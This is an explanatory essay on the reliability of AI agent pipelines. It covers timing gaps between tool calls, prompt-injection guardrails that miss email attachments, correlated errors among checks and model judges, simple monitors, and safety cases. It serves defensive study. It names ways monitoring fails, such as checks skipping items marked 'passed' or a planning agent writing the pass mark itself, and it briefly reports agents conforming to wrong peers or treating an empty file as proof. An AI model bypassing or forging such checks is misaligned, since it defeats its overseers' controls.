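Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 office, travel and banking tasks that require at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, which could have changed since. Combining three defences lowered the share of runs with such a weakness from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three, which is weak evidence that the defences work. The effect on timing was much clearer. In one test, merging two tool calls into one operation shortened the gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the agent no longer reasoned between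 the calls.

Agents that use web browsers have longer gaps, since they may spend ten seconds deciding what to do while the page keeps updating. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. All ten agents failed every test in which a value such as a price changed or something such as a one-time password expired. Three coped with changes in page layout because they selected buttons by identity instead of screen position.

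Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a check that looks for changes to the page just before each action and stops the action if it finds any. The agent had failed in all 14 test cases without the check but failed in none with it, even when the researchers ran each case ten times. A written instruction to watch for page updates had made no measurable difference. With only 14 distinct cases, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19% on new ones. The check also stops actions after harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action.

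Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (*Approved Too Late*, 2026) studied how long approvals remain valid in five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. When they judged the same proposed action again eight simulation steps later, the verdict had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. In two of the systems, nearly half the verdicts had already changed after one step, so a somewhat faster guardrail would have helped little.

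They propose giving each approval its own expiry time, which depends on how close the system is to its limit and how quickly it has been changing:

estimated lifetime = distance from the limit / recent change per step

For example, if a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, and its loss rate is currently 6% and has been changing by 0.5 percentage points per step, the approval lasts eight steps. This method reduced the share of correct approvals that had become wrong after eight steps from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. Shraga and colleagues used a reference checker for the initial approvals to isolate the effect of time, so these figures don't include a language model's mistakes. A sudden change can still invalidate an approval before its estimated expiry.

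Revocation doesn't solve this problem, because the approval may never have been withdrawn. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) finds that a system that checks only for withdrawn permissions passes every test in which someone cancels a task, but fails every test in which the underlying data changes. Comparing versions before acting is also not enough if another change can arrive between the comparison and the action, so the two have to form a single uninterruptible step.

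Peng describes two ways to do this for shared budgets. The system can recheck the balance as part of the transaction that spends the money, or it can reserve the money when the agent first asks. A reservation keeps a manager's approval valid while other payments proceed, but no one else can use that money until the manager decides. Both methods require control over the data that might change. The company can lock its own record of whether it has paid an invoice, but it can't stop a supplier from closing its bank account just before the payment arrives.

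## How gaps in coverage pass along a chain of components

A payment can go wrong even when every verdict is correct and current, if no component examined the part of the email that mattered. Suppose the mailbox guardrail compares each message body with known patterns of hidden instructions but never opens attachments. Each later component summarises the result for the next one.

### From "no known pattern" to "safe"

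| Component | What it records | What any check has read |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | "No known pattern in the message body" | The message body |
| Mail system | "Scanned" | The message body |
| Planning agent | "Safe" | The message body |
| Payment agent | "Verified invoice" | The message body |

Each of these summaries is natural, but the claim grows at each step while the evidence stays the same. "Scanned" leaves out that the guardrail checked only the body, and only for known patterns. "Safe" turns the lack of a finding into a property of the whole email. The observation limit implies that the payment agent can't recover the narrower claim from the word it receives.

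A log of the run might not expose the problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The log would correctly show that the "passed" mark led to the payment, but an auditor would still have to ask whether the mark was evidence about the attachment.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a travel-booking agent finds the departure airport blank and asks for it instead of assuming the head office's airport. An attachments field, like the one in a record modelled on a VSA, would let the planning agent stop in the same way. But if the only fields are "email" and "passed", the handoff omits what the guardrail covered, just as free text does.

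### An attachment that nobody reads

Suppose 100 bad emails arrive, 70 with the bad content in the body and 30 with it in an attachment. The guardrail misses 10% of the bad bodies, so 7 of those emails pass. All 30 emails with bad attachments also pass, which makes 37 in total. The vendor can honestly report a miss rate of 10%, because it tested the guardrail on message bodies, but the company's miss rate is 37%. If these are the only bad emails among 100,000, and the guardrail still blocks 1% of clean ones, about 1 in 2,700 passed emails is bad, instead of the 1 in 9,900 that a 10% miss rate would give.

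The company now adds a scanner in front of the payment agent. The scanner reads bodies and attachments, misses 10% of the bad content in each, and makes mistakes unrelated to the guardrail's. If it always runs, it lets through an average of 0.7 of the 7 bad bodies and 3 of the 30 bad attachments, for a total of 3.7 bad emails.

To save time, a developer might set the scanner to skip any email marked "passed". But every email that reaches the scanner has that mark, because the guardrail blocked the rest. The scanner therefore examines nothing, and all 37 bad emails remain. If the scanner also adds its own "passed" to the emails it skips, the payment agent receives two passes based on one reading of the body.

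| Scanner in front of the payment agent | Bad bodies left, of 70 | Bad attachments left, of 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Reads bodies only and never misses | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Reads attachments only and misses 40% | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Reads both and misses 10% | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Reads both but skips emails marked "passed" | 7 | 30 | 37 |

A mediocre scanner that scans attachments helps more here than a flawless one that scans only message bodies. A company choosing an additional check should therefore consider what it scans before how accurate it is.

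### When two checks miss the same emails

The figure of 3.7 assumes that the scanner is as good at catching the bodies the guardrail missed as it is at catching any others. That is often false. Let m be the miss rate of each check, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same items. Then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m).

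The term m² is the overlap expected by chance, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. If m is 10% and r is 0.5, 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of bad bodies get past both checks, so the scanner misses 55% of the bad bodies that the guardrail let through. In the attachment example, 3.85 bad bodies would remain instead of 0.7, which raises the total from 3.7 to 6.85.

Correlation matters relatively more for better checks. If the miss rate m is 1% and the correlation r is still 0.5, about 0.5% of bad items get past both checks, which is 50 times the 0.01% that multiplying the miss rates would give.

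*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) generalizes the formula to checks with different miss rates and gives the limits on how much their misses can overlap. If one check misses 10% of bad items and the other misses 5%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and would be 0.5% if the misses were independent. Separate test reports from two vendors can't show where in this range a pair falls. Somebody has to run both checks on the same bad items and count how many get past both.

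### Why separately built checks fail together

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs, a method called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult.

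For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

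The effect can be much larger for a guardrail. The earlier guardrail misses 2% of a common kind of hidden instruction and 60% of a rare kind, or 7.8% overall when the common kind makes up nine-tenths of the total. Suppose a second guardrail has the same miss rates, and the two make unrelated mistakes within each kind. Together they miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6% of the instructions, about six times the 0.6% that multiplying 7.8% by itself would give. This can happen even if the vendors didn't copy each other, because an instruction that gets past one guardrail is probably of the rare kind, and the other guardrail misses most of that kind too.

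In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, each program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the variation in difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assume, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. On inputs where most programs fail, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

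These results are averages over all the programs that people might write, so two particular programs could still fail on entirely different inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a later model by Littlewood and Miller in which each program has its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. This favours combining checks that work in different ways, if each does well on the inputs that are hard for the other.

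In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on one million random test cases and compared their results with those of a reference program.

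Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

One California program failed on all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson traced the shared faults they describe to gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than to the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. By a preliminary count, about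 half of all faults appeared in two or more programs.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The researchers also counted any error among 241 results as a failure, so two programs could fail the same test in different ways, which comparing their outputs might have revealed. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating its findings. The study did not find that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and Rushby accept that engineers can't assume independence, but they think it unfair to dismiss diverse programs, since the benefits can be considerable on average.

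The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

### Shared errors among language models

Checks that use language models may overlap even more, since developers train many models on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Reid and colleagues report that in this study of more than 350 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement is unavoidable when a question offers only a few wrong answers.

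Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

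Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into

effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

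By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Kohli also tested whether ambiguous items caused the overlap, using labels from 100 people for each item. Human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's result, which concerns what is difficult for the checks, not for people. But a company can't easily predict which emails will get past several models by asking which ones confuse its staff. The human labels are an imperfect standard, since people disagreed on many of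 the items. Even so, the effective number of judges stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting: 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. These figures don't belong in the formula for joint misses, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even when the forecasters worked independently.

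Gorbett and colleagues studied a case closer to that of two guardrails by counting how often two models both accepted the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models, mostly by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it only reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Pairing across families made little difference because the correlation accounted for only about half of the overlap, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. Buying a second guardrail from a different vendor may therefore help less than buying a more accurate one.

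None of these studies measured how often two guardrails miss the same hidden instructions. As a rough guide, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, two checks that each miss 10% of bad items would both miss 3.3% to 4.5% of them, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Adding a person doesn't guarantee independence either. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than of those it blocked.

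Finding shared errors usually takes labelled examples, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some without any. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The contradictions reveal 6 shared errors, but the other 4 look like ordinary agreement. A company could ask two checks whether an account belongs to a supplier and, separately, whether it doesn't. Finding no contradictions would prove little, because two models can make the same mistake consistently.

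### A complex component with a simple monitor

Littlewood and Rushby's own model avoids having to measure correlation, but it needs a monitor simple enough that it might never fail. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler, so it might have had no design faults.

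Call the complex component A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby show that

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

The argument has three steps:

1. Both components can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B never fails.
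2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If both probabilities are known, a failure of A therefore says nothing about whether B is imperfect, and the two probabilities multiply.

Difficult inputs can't break this bound, because the second step already assumes the worst possible overlap.

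In the payment system, A could be the planning agent, which might draft a payment to an unlisted account once in 1,000 payments. B could be a few lines of code that compare the account number with the approved list. If engineers put the chance of any flaw in that code at 1%, at most about 1 payment in 100,000 would go to an unlisted account. The bound doesn't help if B is a classifier. A classifier known to miss 10% of bad items, for example, is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is pA. Littlewood and Rushby hold that even a single failure during final testing invalidates a claim of perfection.

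The 1% is a judgement about the code, not a measured frequency, and doubts about the two components can be linked. If A fails in testing, assessors may suspect that everybody misunderstood the requirements, including whoever built B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)*, revisit this dependence between beliefs in a later model with a "quasi-perfect" component. Littlewood and Rushby handle it by setting aside a probability C for any cause that would defeat both components:

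P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so lowering pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million but leave the total near 1 in 100,000. In the payment system, a wrong entry on the approved list would be a shared cause of this kind if the planning agent consults the same list.

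The monitor also has to check the right property. In May 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, and that the fault was in the specification. The approved-list monitor could likewise be perfect and still let the company pay a listed supplier for goods nobody ordered.

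Within those limits, a simple monitor, unlike another classifier, gives the company a bound it can calculate without knowing how the two components' failures overlap. But the bound holds only if the monitor checks every payment and the rest of the system acts on the results.

### Checking less after an earlier pass

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London made an emergency landing in Amsterdam. The tanks feeding two of its engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were responsible for moving fuel between the tanks, and the one in charge worked out the right commands but couldn't send them.

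A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could raise its own low-fuel warning. According to the British investigators' report, AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, 9 February 2005* (2007), the plane's warning computer disregarded that unit's data because it determined that at least one of the main fuel computers was still functioning. Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more data. Like the scanner that skips emails marked "passed", the warning computer ignored an independent check because another component appeared to be working. EASA (2006), the European aviation regulator, required new software for the warning computer and changes to its wiring to the separate unit.

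AI agents also tend to build on earlier work without correcting it. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan, and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. This result doesn't show that an earlier approval made them less careful, since they might have missed the same errors anyway.

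Research on conformity is more directly relevant. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed their answers to match what other agents appeared to believe, even when those agents were wrong. They recommend hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own. The company could apply this by removing the "passed" mark from the scanner's input.

Using different models doesn't solve the problem if none of them checks. In the AI Village case, where agents took an empty file as proof that an invented contact list existed, the group included models from different companies. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list by searching its own mailbox.

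People have a similar tendency, called automation bias. Reid and colleagues explain that reviewers come to trust automated outputs too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the output is wrong. They give no figure for how much a "passed" label reduces what a reviewer catches, and Anthropic's study didn't measure it either. A company could measure the effect by planting known-bad drafts in a reviewer's queue and marking a random half of them "passed". The size of the effect matters. In the attachment example, a clerk who reads every email in full and catches 90% of the bad ones would miss 3.7 of the 37. If the mark led the clerk to read only a third of the emails, with the same catch rate for those, about 26 bad ones would remain.

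The people who build checks can also become less careful because another check exists. Knight and Leveson report that advocates of N-version programming thought each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Two teams that maintain guardrails for the same company could easily reason the same way. If each lets its miss rate rise from 10% to 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the two guardrails together miss 12% of bad items (4% if their misses were independent, plus 8% from the correlation), which is worse than a single guardrail with a 10% miss rate.

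## How a safety case uses a runtime check

Two guardrail teams can each let their miss rates rise if nobody has written down how much the company relies on either of them. In the nuclear, rail and aviation industries, engineers record this kind of reliance in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the payment system would have to state how the guardrail's passes support that argument and what else has to be true for the system to be acceptably safe.

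### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a top claim about the whole system. It divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. Each step includes an argument for why the smaller claims establish the larger one. The argument often relies on a side claim, for example that the list of hazards is complete.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim, such as a guardrail test that used only English emails when half the suppliers write in Polish. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hidden instruction that got past the guardrail last week.

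Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the same evidence could easily have turned up if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

weight = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)).

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For example, the guardrail passing an email is evidence for the claim that the email contains no hidden instructions. The guardrail passes 99% of clean emails and 10% of bad ones, so the weight is (0.99 − 0.10) / (0.99 + 0.10), or about 0.82. In Liu's AgentDojo test, PIGuard passed almost as large a share of bad outputs as of harmless ones, so the weight of a pass was about 0.006.

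Evidence about an earlier version of a system can look strong but give no support to claims about the current one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers used the previous version to validate their method of judging test results, but the requirements have since changed slightly, so the validation is not evidence about the new requirements. A vendor's test report on last quarter's classifier has the same weakness unless someone shows that the update since then didn't affect the behaviour it tested.

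A safety case that relies on 3,000 passed tests has to claim that the system passed them in a row and that no failures occurred outside that run. Almost any system will eventually pass 3,000 tests if failures along the way don't count.

### A small safety case for payments

Suppose the company receives 100,000 supplier emails a year, and 100 of them contain hidden instructions. It wants to claim that hidden instructions from suppliers cause, on average, at most 10 wrong payments a year. The guardrail's passes support that claim only if four other claims are true:

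| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the guardrail reads everything in an email that the planning agent reads | A comparison of what each component receives | The planning agent can open a password-protected attachment, and the guardrail can't |
| Miss rate in use: the guardrail misses at most 10% of the bad emails that suppliers actually send | Tests on the company's own kinds of email | Senders have learned what gets through |
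| Timely response: a block always stops the payment before the money leaves | Timed trials, including trials during an outage | The planning agent proceeds when the guardrail doesn't answer |
| Independence: nothing that goes wrong in the planning agent can change or bypass the verdict | Separate permissions and deliberate fault tests | The planning agent can write the "passed" mark itself |

The argument also needs three side claims: at most 100 bad emails arrive each year, each causes at most one wrong payment, and hidden instructions reach the planning agent only by email. If the agent opens links in invoices, the third claim is false, because instructions can also arrive through the linked pages, which the guardrail never reads. If all seven claims hold, the top claim follows by arithmetic. The top claim does not cover an ordinary email with a wrong account number.

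Telling a clerk that "the guardrail passed the email" therefore gives very little of the argument that a payment was safe, because most of the claims in the safety case are about how the guardrail and the rest of the system behave, not about one email.

Doubts about the smaller claims add up. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the four claims in the table and certain of the side claims. If the doubts are independent, its confidence in the top claim should be 0.95^4, or about 81%. Even if they aren't independent, the combined doubt is at most 20% (four times 5%), so its confidence should be at least 80%. To be 95% confident in the top claim, the company would need to be about 98.7% confident in each of the four.

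These percentages are judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings such as "high" or "low". They cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could produce implausible results.

### What a monitor adds to the whole system

A low miss rate still doesn't show how much harm a check prevents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this:

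- **Safety gain:** how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- **Residual hazard:** how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose watched component never makes a mistake.
- **Availability cost:** how much useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the system would have without the monitor. All three measures depend on what the evaluator counts as harm and as useful work.

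An evaluator who counts emails in the payment system would find that the guardrail catches 90 of the 100 bad emails and blocks 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. But suppose the planning agent ignores most hidden instructions by itself, so that only 12 of the 100 bad emails would lead to a wrong payment. Suppose also that 7 of those 12 are among the guardrail's 10 misses, because the subtlest instructions tend to mislead both components, and that each block freezes ten payments to the supplier until a clerk checks the email.

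| | Counting emails | Counting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard without the guardrail | 100 bad emails | 12 wrong payments |
| Safety gain | 90 | 5 |
| Residual hazard | 10 | 7 |
| Availability cost | 999 clean emails blocked | 9,990 payments delayed |

The same guardrail removes 90% of the hazard by one count and 42% by the other.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving simulator. A car used a neural network to detect pedestrians, and a monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. In each of 53 simulations, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. Most of the simulations included rain, glare or another image disturbance.

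The monitor was good at detecting the network's errors. It had a safety gain of 0.187 and a residual hazard of 0.060, so it caught about 76% of the errors, with an availability cost of only 0.065. When the researchers counted accidents and driving time instead, safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075 and the availability cost was 0.800, which means the monitor prevented half the accidents but removed 80% of the driving time.

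The loss of availability grew so much because a single alarm ended the run. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of images, the first would come after about 15 of the run's 220 steps on average. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less time, so the 80% figure depends as much on the response to an alarm as on the monitor. The safety result is also imprecise, because half the accidents means about four out of eight.

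False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In a second experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing place, and a monitor rejected places that seemed to contain roads or buildings. The monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe places but reduced the hazard of the final landings by only about a third. When it rejected a good place, sometimes no other was available, and the drone opened its parachute wherever it was. A guardrail could do similar damage by blocking a supplier's warning about forged invoices because the warning quotes a forged invoice.

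Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to one monitor, one watched component and one setting. Replacing the planning agent's model can therefore change the guardrail's safety gain even if the guardrail is unchanged. In the Trajectory Labs tests, for example, the Claude models resisted so many attacks on their own that no classifier could have had a large safety gain.

### When safety depends on the monitor

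If the company can't show that the planning agent is safe, it may be tempted to rest the whole safety case on the guardrail. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who build machine-learning systems for cars and telecommunications. One complained that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and thought that safety should come from both together.

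Car companies often put a conventional monitor around a trained model and make their safety argument about the monitor. They do this partly because ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard, gives acceptable fault rates for hardware but not for software. For software, it regulates how people develop the code, which fits conventional code better than a trained model.

Engineers then have to provide the assurance for the monitor that they couldn't provide for the model. They have to show that a fault in the model can't disturb the monitor, for instance by overwriting its memory or corrupting its messages. The monitor also has to respond in time on a computer with little spare capacity. In the payment system, a planning agent that uses up a shared server's memory could make the guardrail time out, even if no one attacks either of them.

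Several interviewees also didn't know what their monitors should check. Many models report a confidence score, but it was unclear how the score related to correct behaviour. One interviewee couldn't investigate further because the supplier kept the model's details secret. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between model and monitor, which could also make the monitor smaller and faster. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common the worry is.

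Relying on a monitor is sound engineering if the monitor is easier to assure than the component it watches. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends using monitors to reduce the trust a machine-learning component needs, as long as engineers don't assume the two fail independently. The approved-list check is easier to assure than a planning agent, but a guardrail that is itself a learned classifier may not be. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect, or even possibly perfect, learned model exists for any real-world application.

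### Certificates that carry their conditions

The guardrail's vendor doesn't know what the company does with a pass, and the company can't inspect the classifier, so a modular safety case divides the argument between them. Each party states what its component guarantees and what that guarantee assumes about the rest of the system. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the company may rely on a guarantee only after showing that the guarantee's assumptions hold, often by citing another component's guarantee.

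Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, put these statements into a form that software can evaluate while the system runs. According to *WAP* (2021), which discusses ConSerts for systems that connect to one another during operation, safety experts or an authorised body should issue each certificate after a stringent manual check of the safety argument. The certificate contains several possible guarantees. Which of them applies depends on what other components guarantee and on runtime evidence, meaning facts that the system can check for itself. A ConSert for the guardrail might look like this:

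| What the mail system must guarantee | Runtime evidence | What the guardrail then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| It supplies the body and all attachments | The certified version is running and opened every attachment | It misses at most 10% of hidden instructions anywhere in the email |
| It supplies the body | The certified version is running | It misses at most 10% of hidden instructions in the body |
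| Nothing | None | Nothing |

The planning agent could also have a certificate that allows automatic payment only if the guardrail gives the guarantee in the first row. When an email arrives with a locked attachment, the guardrail can give only the guarantee in the second row, so the draft goes to a clerk. Among established engineering methods, a ConSert is probably the closest counterpart to a pass that is reported together with its conditions.

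*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) explains that engineers wanted such certificates because traditional safety assurance needs a complete understanding of a system and its surroundings, which nobody has when components join and change during operation. The survey also describes an earlier proposal by Rushby to carry out part of certification at runtime, using runtime verification methods.

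A ConSert can test only conditions that some component can observe. The guardrail's miss rate also holds only if the company's bad emails resemble those in the vendor's test. No component can establish this from one email, so somebody has to defend the assumption in the manual safety argument.

Assumptions can also be circular. The guardrail's guarantee might assume that the planning agent never rewrites and resubmits a blocked email, while the planning agent's guarantee that it never does so might assume that no hidden instruction gets past the guardrail. Each certificate would then be correct as written even if both guarantees failed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical AI systems, warns more generally that verified components can form an untrustworthy system if their assumptions are incompatible.

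A single guaranteed miss rate may itself be too coarse. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night, and update it as data comes in. They also keep track of how little evidence each guarantee rests on:

uncertainty = W / (number of observations + W).

W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here 2 ("caught" and "missed"). Suppose the guardrail has caught 898 of 998 hidden instructions in plain text and 6 of 8 in scanned documents. The uncertainty is 0.2% for plain text and 20% for scans. Pooling the data gives a catch rate of about 90%. If we keep the two formats separate and treat the outcomes as equally likely where evidence is lacking, the expected catch rate is 89.9% for plain text and 70% for scans. If a fifth of the company's bad emails are scans, the overall expected catch rate falls to about 86%.

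Herd and colleagues suggest that one component's guarantees could serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions, but they have tested the method only on single components.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can become a credential too, if people act on its conclusion without reading the argument. On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

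The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to passages from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case was finished in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire. The review found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But during those years the aircraft had aged, engineers had modified it, and the air force had started using it more heavily.

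*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case came to have so much influence. The air force outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

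Anyone who later relied on the statement "the Nimrod has a safety case" was in much the same position as the payment agent. Haddon-Cave found that audits offered little protection because they tended to examine how a safety case was written rather than its substance. He also repeats safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that claim all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to a hazard log, when the entries in that log may be much less straightforward.

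The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when people use them properly.

The Nimrod disaster shows that an aircraft can have a long, expensive safety case and still have an obvious fatal hazard, but one disaster can't show whether safety cases work in general. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that a well-known critique gave the Nimrod too much space compared with research on the benefits of safety cases. It adds that proving a safety case prevented an accident is hard. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the state of the field, finds very little research that tests whether the method works.

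### Keeping the doubts in the record

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be safe, so they may interpret the evidence in its favor. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this confirmation bias. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. When that isn't yet possible, the people writing the case can add a side claim that amounts to "something is missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported.

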